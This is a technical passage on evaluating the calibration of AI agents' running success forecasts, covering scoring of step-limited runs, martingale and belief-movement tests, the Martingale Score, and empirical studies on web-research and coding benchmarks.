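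These results depend on strong assumptions. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, and the mix of difficulties must not change with task length. Interpreting the result as a hazard within a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task. Otherwise, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs. The claim that hazards fall within tasks therefore now has little support, and the claim that they rise is supported only if these assumptions hold.

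Neither claim helps a forecaster much during a run. An agent's tenth step doesn't correspond to a fixed number of minutes of human work, and a curve across tasks of different lengths doesn't show how likely a run is to fail at step 11 if it hasn't failed in the first ten. Estimating that probability requires step-by-step records of repeated runs.

### Scoring forecasts in stopped runs

An evaluator who wants only the probability of eventual success still has to decide what to do with runs that hit a limit. Raghu and colleagues extended their trajectory score to cover them. If a run stops at step Z without an outcome, the score for each earlier forecast is

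q_Z S(F_t, 1) + (1 − q_Z) S(F_t, 0),

where q_Z is the true chance that the run would have succeeded if allowed to continue. In effect, the evaluator gives the run partial credit as a success. For the fast agent, the average label is then 0.507 × 1 + 0.304 × 0 + 0.189 × 0.625 = 0.625. This is the chance of eventual success with no limit, so the honest forecast of that event is still the best one.

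The extension is exact only if the stop adds no information about the outcome beyond the run's history. A step limit fixed in advance meets this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look bad may not. Such stops also raise separate problems for decisions. The score doesn't measure forecasts the agent would have made after step Z, and its weights must still be independent of the run's outcome.

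The main practical obstacle is finding q_Z. The evaluator can resume stopped runs many times, as Raghu and colleagues did on HotpotQA, or estimate q_Z with a model. Errors in the estimate carry over to the forecasts. If the evaluator put q_Z at 0.4 for the fast agent instead of 0.625, the best opening forecast would be 0.507 + 0.189 × 0.4 = 0.58.

When nobody has estimated q_Z, Raghu and colleagues suggest setting it to zero, which treats every stopped run as a failure. They show that the best forecast is then the probability that the run will finish within the limit and succeed. For the fast agent, this probability is 0.507 at the start, 0.354 at step 10 and 0.213 at step 15. The score is still proper, but for success within the limit rather than eventual success. An agent that honestly reports its 0.625 chance of eventual success therefore scores worse than one that takes the limit into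 account.

Raghu and colleagues applied the shortcut to WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent looks for a product that matches a request. They excluded 192 of 500 runs that ended because the agent's output was malformed. Of the other 308, 163 finished and 145 reached the step limit. The runs that reached the limit were about three times as long as the finished ones (30.0 steps compared with 9.9). The agent's average confidence differed by only 0.007 between the two groups, so it was almost no help in predicting which runs would run out of steps.

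The recalibrated confidence had an average log score of −0.816 nats on the finished runs alone, worse than the −0.693 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. Including the stopped runs as failures raised the average to −0.657, a gain of 0.159 with a 95% interval from 0.133 to 0.188. The average rose without any improvement in the forecasts, because low forecasts score well on runs that the evaluator has declared failures. The two averages imply a score of about −0.478 for the stopped runs, which corresponds to a typical success forecast of 0.38.

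The gain depends on the assumption that none of the stopped runs would have succeeded. If 24% would have, as in the resumed HotpotQA runs, and the forecasts were all near 0.38, the overall score would be about −0.71 and the gain about 0.10. This estimate is rough because the two benchmarks differ and nobody resumed the WebShop runs. For another signal, based on token probabilities, the shortcut lowered the score by 2.07 nats because that signal's forecasts were mostly high. So how stopped runs are treated can determine which signal looks better.

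### When running out of steps is a failure

Whether a stopped run is a failure or missing data depends on what the agent is forecasting. A useful test is whether a success one step after the limit would have counted. If a customer will pay for only 30 steps, a run that needs 31 has failed, so its outcome is known. An honest agent that knows the limit should lower its forecast as the limit approaches.

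If the researcher chose a 30-step limit only to save money, and the agent would have more steps in actual use, the outcome of a run stopped at the limit is missing. Counting that run as a failure penalises forecasters who correctly predict success on tasks that take longer. It is better to estimate q_Z by resuming a sample of the stopped runs, even if this takes extra computing.

Whether a malformed run counts as a failure can depend on the user. Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 such runs on WebShop because these errors are probably linked to whether a run succeeds, so the runs can't be treated as neutrally censored. But to a shopper, an agent that breaks down because of its own malformed output has failed. By that standard, 38% of the original runs were failures that neither WebShop score includes.

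A forecaster can avoid committing to one definition by giving three probabilities: success within the limit, failure within it, and neither. For the fast agent these are 0.507, 0.304 and 0.189. If the limit is final, the probability of success is 0.507. Someone who could extend the run adds 0.189 times the chance that a run unfinished at the limit would succeed if extended, and can then judge whether the increase justifies the extra steps.

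## Testing whether forecasts are revised as evidence warrants

If an agent revises its forecasts as evidence warrants, nobody should be able to predict which way it will revise them next. If the agent forecasts a 0.7 chance of success at step 5 and its supervisor can tell that it will forecast about 0.6 at step 6, the evidence for 0.6 must already exist at step 5, and the agent should have forecast 0.6 then.

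Revisions can reveal errors that no single forecast shows. Suppose, in the example with two checks, that an agent says 0.8 or 0.2 after the first check, then loses track of the result and returns to 0.5. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated at every step, since 80% of runs succeed when it says 0.8, 20% when it says 0.2, and half when it says 0.5. But anyone who sees the 0.8 can predict the later change to 0.5. Agents on long tasks are prone to this mistake because many drop or summarise old text to save room.

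Revisions also provide more evidence than outcomes do, and provide it sooner. A run has only one outcome, which may take hours and never comes if the run hits a limit. A run with thirty forecasts has twenty-nine revisions, which an evaluator can check without a grader.

### Why an honest forecast has no trend

The true success probability at the next step is q_{t+1} = E[Y | H_{t+1}]. From step t, its expected value is

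E[q_{t+1} | H_t] = E[ E[Y | H_{t+1}] | H_t ] = E[Y | H_t] = q_t.

The middle equality is the law of total expectation. The success rate from the current point is the average of the success rates after each possible next step, weighted by the probability of that step. A sequence with this property is a martingale. It may rise in one run and fall in another, but the average change from any given history is zero.

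The derivation assumes that the event stays the same and that the history only grows. If someone doubles the step limit halfway through, the forecasts will jump because they now concern an easier event. If the agent forgets something, H_{t+1} no longer contains H_t, and the middle equality fails.

The sample also has to include finished runs, with the outcome as their last value. If an evaluator tested only the runs still going, honest forecasts would drift downward, as with the fast agent nearing its step limit in the discussion of timing.

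### From economic forecasts to agents

Economists developed these tests for forecasts of a single event, such as next year's growth, that a forecaster revises many times. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf showed that a rational forecaster's revisions should fluctuate randomly, and examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) introduced the term weak efficiency for forecasts whose revisions and errors are uncorrelated with past revisions. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests the revisions were positively correlated, meaning that forecasters who had just raised a forecast tended to raise it again.

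One explanation is that forecasters don't like to change their minds abruptly. Suppose an agent in the example always goes halfway from its last forecast to the true probability. After the first check, its forecast is 0.65 or 0.35 instead of 0.8 or 0.2. From 0.65, it moves to 0.80 in four runs out of five and to 0.425 in the fifth, so its average next forecast is 0.725. A supervisor who has seen the forecast rise by 0.15 can expect it to rise by another 0.075.

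A few revisions of one forecast can't establish such a pattern. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) therefore pools forecasts of different events to get a more powerful test. Evaluators of agents can likewise pool forecasts from different runs, which are much easier to collect than years of economic data.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, connected these tests to calibration. They define a sequence as auto-calibrated if each forecast is the correct probability given all the forecasts up to that point. For a success-or-failure outcome, this means

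F_t = P(Y = 1 | F_1, …, F_t) at every step.

The forgetful agent above fails this test, since 80% of the runs in which it says 0.8 and then 0.5 succeed.

Their theorem states that a sequence is auto-calibrated exactly when F_1, F_2, …, F_T, Y is a martingale. One direction is the derivation above, with the past forecasts in place of the full history. The other direction works backward from the outcome. If the last revision, from F_T to Y, averages zero given all the forecasts, then F_T is the correct probability. If the revision from F_{T−1} to F_T also averages zero, then F_{T−1} is correct too, and so on back to the first forecast. Without Y at the end of the sequence, the forecasts could form a martingale and still be miscalibrated.

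### A test with artificial outcomes

Wilkinson and Ferro's test applies to forecasts of any kind of outcome. For a probability of success, it works as follows:

1. Take two neighbouring forecasts, F_t and F_{t+1}.
2. Draw an artificial outcome that is a success with probability F_{t+1}.
3. If it is a failure, pick a random number between 0 and 1 − F_t. If it is a success, pick one between 1 − F_t and 1.
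4. Do the same for the last forecast, using the real outcome.

If the sequence is auto-calibrated, these numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is because F_{t+1} equals F_t on average, so the number falls in the upper part of the range with probability F_t, which is also the length of that part.

The test is valid for binary outcomes, but it wastes much of the evidence because it replaces each forecast with a random yes-or-no outcome. For example, suppose we compare the first two checks in 1,000 runs of the agent that goes halfway. The artificial-outcome test should find 300 numbers between 0.35 and 0.65 if the agent revises its forecasts correctly, but it finds about 335, which is 2.4 standard errors too many. Wilkinson and Ferro suggest also checking whether the numbers are related to earlier forecasts, which would raise this to about 5 standard errors. But averaging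 the second revisions, counted as positive when they continue in the direction of the first, gives 0.075, about 16 standard errors from zero.

Testing the whole forecast distribution, not just its average, is useful when an outcome can take many values. In one of Wilkinson and Ferro's examples, a forecaster gets the average right but assumes four times the true variance at each step. Revisions of the average look perfect, and only a test of the whole distribution detects the error. This error can't occur in a forecast of task success or failure, because the probability of success also determines the variance.

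Their test has an advantage over the simple average because it requires no assumptions about how large or variable the revisions are. They know of no such test for martingales in general. Because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, another test is also possible, in which someone bets against the forecasts.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a way to compare how much a forecaster changes its mind with how much it should. Movement is the squared revision, (F_{t+1} − F_t)². Uncertainty is F(1 − F), which is 0.25 at a forecast of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For an honest forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

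To see why, subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement:

(F_{t+1} − F_t)² − [F_t(1 − F_t) − F_{t+1}(1 − F_{t+1})] = (2F_t − 1)(F_t − F_{t+1}).

The squares of F_{t+1} cancel, which leaves (2F_t − 1)(F_t − F_{t+1}). The first factor is already fixed at step t, and the second averages zero if the sequence is a martingale. The average difference is therefore zero at every step, whatever the task or the kind of evidence the agent finds.

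In the example, the truthful forecaster's average uncertainty equals its expected Brier loss at each stage. It falls by 0.09 at the first check, 0.09 at the second and 0.07 at the outcome, when it reaches zero. Movement equals the reduction at each stage. It is 0.3² = 0.09 at the first check and 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.09 at the second. At the outcome, it is the Brier loss of the last forecast, 0.07.

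Now consider an agent that overreacts to the first check, saying 0.95 or 0.05, and reports the true probability after the second:

| Stage | Truthful: movement | Truthful: fall in uncertainty | Overreacting: movement | Overreacting: fall in uncertainty | Overreacting: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| Second check | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.1125 | −0.0225 | 0.135 |
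| Outcome | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |

Over the two checks, the overreacting agent's forecasts have a movement of 0.315 but reduce its uncertainty by only 0.18. The excess is 0.135, so the movement is 75% larger than the reduction in uncertainty justifies.

All of the excess appears at the second check, although the agent made its mistake at the first. The factor 2F_t − 1 is zero at a forecast of 0.5, so a revision that starts there adds no excess, however mistaken it is. The error shows up at the second check because the agent corrects itself there. If the agent had repeated 0.95 or 0.05 until the end, the excess would have appeared at the outcome.

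Here the revisions are also better evidence than the outcomes, because the second forecast is accurate and so is a less noisy estimate of the true chance of success than a single success or failure. After 100 runs, the average excess at the second check would be about 5 standard errors from zero. Comparing the forecasts after the first check with the outcomes would put the error about 3.75 standard errors from zero. This advantage would disappear if the later forecasts were inaccurate.

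### How much data the test needs

Movement is never negative, so a forecaster who revises properly can't often have far more of it than expected. If the first forecast is 0.5, the expected total movement by the end of the run is 0.25. If movement reached 5 in more than 5% of runs, those runs alone would push the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin tighten this limit from 5 to about 2.07. Each swing between 0.2 and 0.8 adds 0.36, so six such swings in one run are enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the agent is revising properly.

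A single run can't show that an agent revises its forecasts too little. Suppose a task has fifty steps, each with the same small risk of a fatal mistake, and half of the runs succeed. In a successful run, the correct forecast rises from 0.5 to 1 by about 0.01 a step, so its total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is only about 0.005. Failed runs offset this with one large drop each, and their movement averages about 0.495. An evaluator who saw only a successful run might think that the agent was ignoring the evidence.

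The natural test for many runs together is whether their average excess differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this test only if total movement is at least 3, because the usual approximations can fail badly when all the movements are tiny. If movement averages 0.25 per run, about a dozen runs would reach that total.

Noise is a bigger problem for agents. If an agent's answers vary randomly around the right probability, the changes from one answer to the next count as movement. Noise with a standard deviation of s adds 2s² per forecast. That is only 0.005 if s is 0.05, but over fifty forecasts it adds up to 0.25, which equals the expected movement of an honest forecaster that starts at 0.5. An evaluator could therefore mistake a steady agent with slightly noisy answers for one that overreacts. Comparing forecasts ten steps apart, or averaging several answers at each step, would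 reduce the problem.

### What too much or too little movement suggests

Positive excess means forecasts tend to drift back towards 0.5, as they do after an overreaction. Negative excess means they tend to drift further from 0.5, as they do when an agent reacts too little at first and catches up later. The agent that goes halfway has an excess of −0.0225 at the second check.

Augenblick and Rabin show that positive excess can come from giving new evidence too much weight or old evidence too little. Negative excess can come from the opposite errors. Telling these causes apart requires knowing the right probabilities, which is rarely possible with people. With agents, evaluators can estimate them by resuming saved runs. An agent that overreacts to new evidence will be too certain, while one that neglects old evidence won't be certain enough.

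Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty in forecasts by over 3,000 people on nearly 300 questions about world events. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. An algorithm that predicted baseball results play by play had slightly too little movement, so automated forecasts can also be revised by the wrong amount. In prices from a large betting market, movement and reduction in uncertainty were nearly equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

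An average near zero can hide two errors that cancel. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about an event with a starting probability of 0.5. The experimenters controlled the signals, so they could compare each answer with the correct one instead of using the excess measure, which can't detect errors in revisions that start from 0.5. People reacted too strongly to signals that should have moved them to less than 0.6, and too weakly to signals that should have moved them to two-thirds or more. The weakest signals had about twice the effect they should have. Their fitted curve, which is applied to log-odds, turns a correct 0.52 into 0.53 and a correct 0.80 into 0.76.

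The same pattern appeared in markets with real money. In more than 20,000 sporting events and in options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much early on, when most news is weak evidence about the final result, and too little near the end, when it is strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues couldn't observe the strength of the news, so they used the time left as a stand-in.

Agents also receive many weak signals, such as the contents of another file, and a few strong ones, such as the result of a full set of tests. An evaluator should therefore calculate the excess separately for steps with weak signals and steps with strong ones. A single figure for the whole run couldn't show whether agents make the same errors as people.

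### Betting against the forecasts

The agent's current forecast can be treated as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the run succeeds and nothing if it fails. Someone who buys the contract at step t and sells it at step t + 1 makes a profit of F_{t+1} − F_t. If the forecasts are a martingale, no trading rule based on past forecasts can make money on average.

*Logic of subjective probability* (Vovk, 2023) uses bets of this kind to give probabilities a testable meaning. A sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the forecaster, but may never make a bet that could lead to debt. The sceptic's capital measures the evidence against the forecasts. Ville's inequality, which also underlies the thresholds for alarms, implies that if the forecasts are honest, the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Vovk borrows a scale on which a capital above 10 is strong evidence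 and above 100 is decisive. The likelihood ratio that Sadhuka and colleagues use to stop failing runs works like the capital of a sceptic who bets against the run's success.

Against the overreacting agent, the sceptic could sell ten contracts per unit of capital after the first check if the forecast is 0.95, and buy ten if it is 0.05. The forecast can move against the sceptic by at most 0.05, so the sceptic can lose at most half of the capital. In four runs out of five, the forecast doesn't move and the capital stays the same. In the fifth, the forecast moves by 0.75 in the sceptic's favour, which multiplies the capital by 8.5. After three such reversals, which take 15 runs on average, the capital is 614 times its starting value.

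The sceptic has to choose each bet before seeing the revision it applies to. With enough rules to choose from afterwards, one of them will have made money by luck. And a rule that makes no money proves little, since another might have. Each common test of revisions corresponds to one rule:

| Test | Bet on the next revision | Makes money if forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Excess movement | Sell 2F_t − 1 contracts | drift back towards 0.5 |
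| Correlation between revisions | Buy F_t − F_{t−1} contracts | keep moving in the same direction |
| Martingale Score | Buy F_t minus the average forecast | drift away from the average |

Buying a negative number of contracts means selling them. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the excess movement test detected the common errors they studied better than the correlation test did. They expect the correlation test to do better if an agent overreacts and corrects itself one step later. Neither test is designed to catch an agent whose forecasts drift steadily upwards in every run. Against such an agent, the sceptic should simply buy contracts.

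### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the last test in the table to language models. They regress each change in belief on the belief before it:

change = β₁ × (previous belief) + β₀ + error.

The score is β₁, which should be zero for a martingale. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Like the other tests of revisions, this one can be run without knowing the outcomes.

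The study covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, and three kinds of question. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, took positions on contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each step of the reasoning expressed a belief.

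In step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a score of 0.037, the expected gap between a belief at 0.8 and one at 0.2 grows by only 0.022 in one step, but it would roughly double over twenty steps if the pattern continued. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no special instruction.

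With debate, by contrast, only 6 of the 18 scores on forecasting questions were positive, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the entrenchment isn't a fixed property of the models, though debate also makes them argue for opposing sides, which may hide their own tendency to become entrenched.

Random errors in the ratings probably didn't cause the positive scores. If the rater rates one belief too high, the next change will look like a fall, which pushes the score down. A consistent error is harder to rule out. A model may have settled on an answer from the start but express it cautiously at first and firmly at the end. The ratings would then rise or fall predictably, and He and colleagues would record entrenchment even though the model's view never changed.

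The name can mislead too, because an agent that reacts too little to evidence also gets a positive score. The agent that goes halfway scores +0.5 at the second check, and the overreacting agent scores −0.33. Neither is entrenched in the ordinary sense. The score shows in which direction the revisions are predictable, but not why.

On the forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero also had higher Brier losses. Setups with scores near zero had a loss just below 0.25, which is what a constant forecast of 0.5 would get, and those with scores near 0.04 did worse. He et al. describe this link as causal, but it comes from comparing different models and prompts, and a weaker model might have both faults for some other reason. They couldn't show the link for paper decisions.

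The study covered only what happens as a model reasons without new outside evidence, whereas an agent gets new evidence from the results of its own actions. The models it tested are also now quite old. But the score is easy to calculate from an agent's running forecasts, and wouldn't require a second model to guess the agent's beliefs.

### Training for consistent revisions

A model's probabilities can also drift when it has nothing to learn. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Those answers are no evidence about the question, but the average probabilities the model gave to the options shifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt largely removed the shift. Kim and colleagues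 also trained models with a penalty for this kind of inconsistency, which reduced the drift without reducing accuracy. A stable average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't guarantee one, since upward and downward drifts could cancel.

A much older method builds the same consistency into training. In temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, training moves the forecast F_t a small fraction of the way towards the next forecast, F_{t+1}, after each step, and moves the last forecast of the run towards the outcome. These adjustments cancel out on average only when the forecasts have no predictable trend left. The outcome matters as much here as in Wilkinson and Ferro's theorem, because without it a predictor could satisfy the rule by always giving the same number.

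Training an agent simply to make small revisions would be a mistake, because a penalty on squared revisions before the outcome would be 0.18 for the truthful forecaster in the example and zero for a constant forecaster. Temporal-difference learning avoids this problem by treating the next forecast as a fixed target. The earlier forecast moves towards the later one, so a forecast that has just been updated on good evidence isn't pulled back towards an older one.

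### Appropriate sharpening

Forecasts sharpen when they move towards 0 or 1. Sharpening is appropriate when success rates match the forecasts. For example, among runs in which the agent gave the same series of forecasts ending in 0.95, 95% should succeed. This requirement is auto-calibration, and it implies that uncertainty falls on average by exactly the expected movement.

An agent's uncertainty may well rise during a single run. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of success and is about to run its tests. There is a 0.8 chance that the tests confirm the task will succeed, and a 0.2 chance that they reveal a problem that lowers the probability of success to 0.5. If they reveal the problem, the agent's uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Averaged over both outcomes, it still falls from 0.09 to 0.05. An agent that never became less certain during a run would have to ignore unexpected problems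 like this one.

The overreacting agent becomes confident too soon. After the first check, its stated uncertainty is 0.0475, while the true figure is 0.16. After the second, its average uncertainty rises to 0.07, whereas a truthful forecaster's average uncertainty never rises. The error would also harm a supervisor who stops runs when the forecast falls below 0.1. With the overreacting agent's forecasts, this rule interrupts 20% of the successful runs instead of 4%, and catches 80% of the failures instead of 76%. The alarms come one stage earlier, but only because the agent's forecasts are more confident than the evidence warrants at that stage.

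### Why a constant forecast passes

An agent that forecasts 0.5 at every step of the example learns nothing from either check, yet it passes every test in this section. Its revisions are zero until the outcome arrives, and the last one averages zero because half of the runs succeed. Its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both 0.25, and no trading rule makes money against it. The forecaster that ignores only the second check passes too. A martingale test can show that an agent misuses the information reflected in its forecasts, but it cannot detect an agent that consistently ignores information.

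A test that leaves out the outcome is weaker still, because an agent that always says 0.9 would pass it even if only half of its runs succeed. Wilkinson and Ferro point out that testing a well-calibrated sequence against an unrelated event changes only the last value in their test, so the overall result will probably look fine. This could happen if an agent forecasts whether its code will run, but the grader checks whether the code does what the user asked. An evaluator should therefore test the final revision, from the last forecast to the outcome, separately from the others.

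These tests also need to be paired with a measure of resolution, such as the trajectory score's improvement over a constant forecast. Movement can serve as that measure for an auto-calibrated agent that starts every run at the overall success rate, because its total expected movement by a given step equals its resolution at that step. For the truthful forecaster, this is 0.09 after the first check and 0.18 after the second. Among agents that pass the tests, the one that moves more before the outcome is therefore the better forecaster. Without the tests, the same comparison would rank the overreacting agent first, because its movement of 0.315 is the largest.

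## Whether agents' forecasts improve during a run

Early in a run, an agent's forecast is usually a poor guide to how the run will end. Such a forecast can't warn anyone in time, but it may still be sound when scored as a probability, since 0.5 is the right forecast for a run that is equally likely to succeed or fail. A better forecaster would help if the current one is overlooking evidence, but if the outcome is still open, a supervisor can only wait.

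### What a low early AUROC can mean

In the example with two checks, the truthful forecaster's AUROC is 0.50 at the start, 0.80 after the first check and 0.94 after the second. Ranking runs by their true probability of success gives the highest AUROC possible, so no forecaster with the same information could score higher, and the 0.50 at the start is due to the task.

A poor forecaster can have the same low AUROC as a perfect one. If the first check moved the probability only to 0.6 or 0.4, instead of 0.8 or 0.2, a perfect forecaster would have an AUROC of 0.60. If the check did move the probability to 0.8 or 0.2, a forecaster that misread one result in three would also have an AUROC of 0.60, and if it had learned to forecast 0.6 and 0.4, it would be perfectly calibrated too. An evaluator who saw only forecasts and outcomes couldn't tell the two forecasters apart.

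Some results show a fault in a forecaster even when nobody knows the true probabilities. If another forecaster ranks the runs better from the same history, the first has failed to use some of the information in it. If a forecaster's AUROC on the same runs falls as they progress, it has lost information, because repeating its earlier forecasts would have kept the AUROC from falling. If its forecasts for a set of runs at the same step average well above the share that succeed, they are too high, however uncertain the outcomes are.

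### Confidence during web research

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents' confidence during long research tasks. It used 646 questions from the benchmarks BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web; BrowseComp-zh, its Chinese counterpart; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems from which it took only the text questions. Five open-weight models attempted each question eight times. They could take up to 80 actions per run, each a web search or a page visit, and had to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every action.

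The table gives the AUROC of this confidence, averaged over the three benchmarks, for runs of at least 11 steps:

| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

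The mean at completion was 0.85. Halfway through the run, confidence and four measures based on token probabilities all had means of 0.60 or lower, and even at 90% of the run all were below 0.70. The lowest confidence an agent had stated so far did slightly better, at 0.62 halfway through, but classifiers that used all five signals did no better than confidence alone.

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to what they call path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence started at 70% and fell to 55% while it changed direction twice, then rose to 95% once it found the right man. Its early forecasts were based on searches it later gave up.

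Changes of approach were counted by searching the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". At least one appeared in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. In the five steps before the last change, the correlation between confidence and a correct answer stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the change, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Differences in question difficulty don't seem to explain this rise. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last change to 0.74 five steps after it on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

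This fits the idea that the outcome stays open until the agent settles on a direction, but doesn't prove it. Nobody can tell during a run which change of direction will be the last. The rise may also only show that agents know more when they are nearly finished.

Results on coding tasks give the idea some further support. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7's confidence half-way through a run had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with roughly 0.6 on the research tasks. The two Qwen models had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.66 on Terminal-Bench. Agents changed direction in only half of the Terminal-Bench runs. Li and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's early actions matter more because they change files, whereas a failed search changes nothing. Another possibility is that hard coding tasks are easier to recognise as hard, which would also raise an AUROC calculated across tasks.

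One result points the other way. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read the unfinished BrowseComp runs of GLM-4.7 and judge the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches:

| Share of the run completed | AUROC of the agent's confidence | AUROC of the outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
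| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

If a monitor can score 0.68 halfway through a run, a perfect forecaster would score at least as high, so an agent that scores 0.56 is missing available evidence. Changes of direction therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### What the agents were asked

The main prompt in this experiment had agents rate their confidence that the current step would yield "high-value, relevant information". An agent can be right to expect a search to find something relevant even if it never answers the question. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, and only 31% of the runs succeeded. Li and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the ratings were not forecasts of task success.

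Two other prompts, tried with one of the models, Qwen3.5-122B, produced the same late jump. These prompts came closer to asking for the agent's chance of success, since they asked for the probability that continuing along the current path would lead to the correct answer. But an agent that often changes path can have a good chance of success even when its current path is bad. Suppose one agent gives its current path a 0.3 chance and, if that fails, will have time for another approach that works half the time. Its chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A second agent gives its path a 0.5 chance and has no time for anything else. If both answer the prompt honestly, the second agent reports the higher probability, though the first is more likely to succeed.

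The low early values show that confidence in a search or a lead is a poor substitute for a running forecast, but not how well these models would forecast their own success if asked. The difference between such confidence and a forecast matters less at the end of the run, when the current path is the only one left.

### Half-way through a run of unknown length

Li and colleagues place each forecast by the fraction of the run's final length that had passed when it was made, which a supervisor doesn't know until the run is over. This choice can also distort the results, as the fast agent from the discussion of timing shows. At each step, that agent succeeds with probability 0.05 and fails with probability 0.03, and a run still unfinished after 20 steps counts as a failure. Unfinished runs at the same step are indistinguishable, so no forecaster can beat an AUROC of 0.50 at any given step.

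Suppose an evaluator compares forecasts at each run's halfway point. Runs that hit the limit are then at step 10, and nearly all the others are at an earlier step. A forecaster that only counts steps, and lowers its forecast as the count rises, would have an AUROC of about 0.69. It appears to predict failure because the evaluator used each run's final length to choose when to compare the forecasts.

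This weakens the result for the outside monitor. A longer run has more failed searches by its halfway point, so if failed BrowseComp runs tend to be longer, part of the monitor's 0.68 comes from their length. Comparing the monitor with the agent at fixed steps, among runs still going, would show how large that part is.

A supervisor can tell when a run ends, and Li and colleagues tested a rule that acts at that point. If the agent's final confidence is below 0.9, it starts again from scratch, knowing that its last answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in total. They compared this with a rule that has the agent pause and replan whenever its confidence drops below 0.8 during the run. Restarting after the run gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps in all six combinations of two models and three benchmarks.

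That is useful advice for research agents, but it doesn't isolate the value of late confidence. The two rules differ in both when the agent acts and what it does, and a fresh attempt may help more than a pause regardless of what triggers either one. Comparison with a rule that restarts runs at random, at the same total cost, would show how much the confidence contributes.

### Estimates that fall and estimates that rise

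Kaddour and colleagues did ask for the probability of success. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one at work, read the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. The tasks were 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark on which fixes typically involve several files:

| Model | Success rate | Average estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
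| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 | 0.67, 0.63, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.22 | 0.87, 0.80, 0.67 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.58, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

The estimates began far too high, then fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The fall did almost nothing to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, because the average estimates for the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs (by 0.46) than in failed ones (by 0.38). With only 22 to 35 successes per model, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.06 to 0.07, so the apparent improvement in Gemini's AUROC and decline in Claude's could both be chance.

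Forecasts that fall during a run aren't necessarily a fault. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the fast agent's runs, honest forecasts average about 0.48, 0.44 and 0.38, although 51% of the runs succeed. Forecasts for successful runs jump to 1 only when the runs end, so all three measurements miss the rises that would balance this fall. Claude's low average of 0.17 at the last checkpoint may partly reflect this. But the effect lowers forecasts, so it can't explain why the early estimates were so high.

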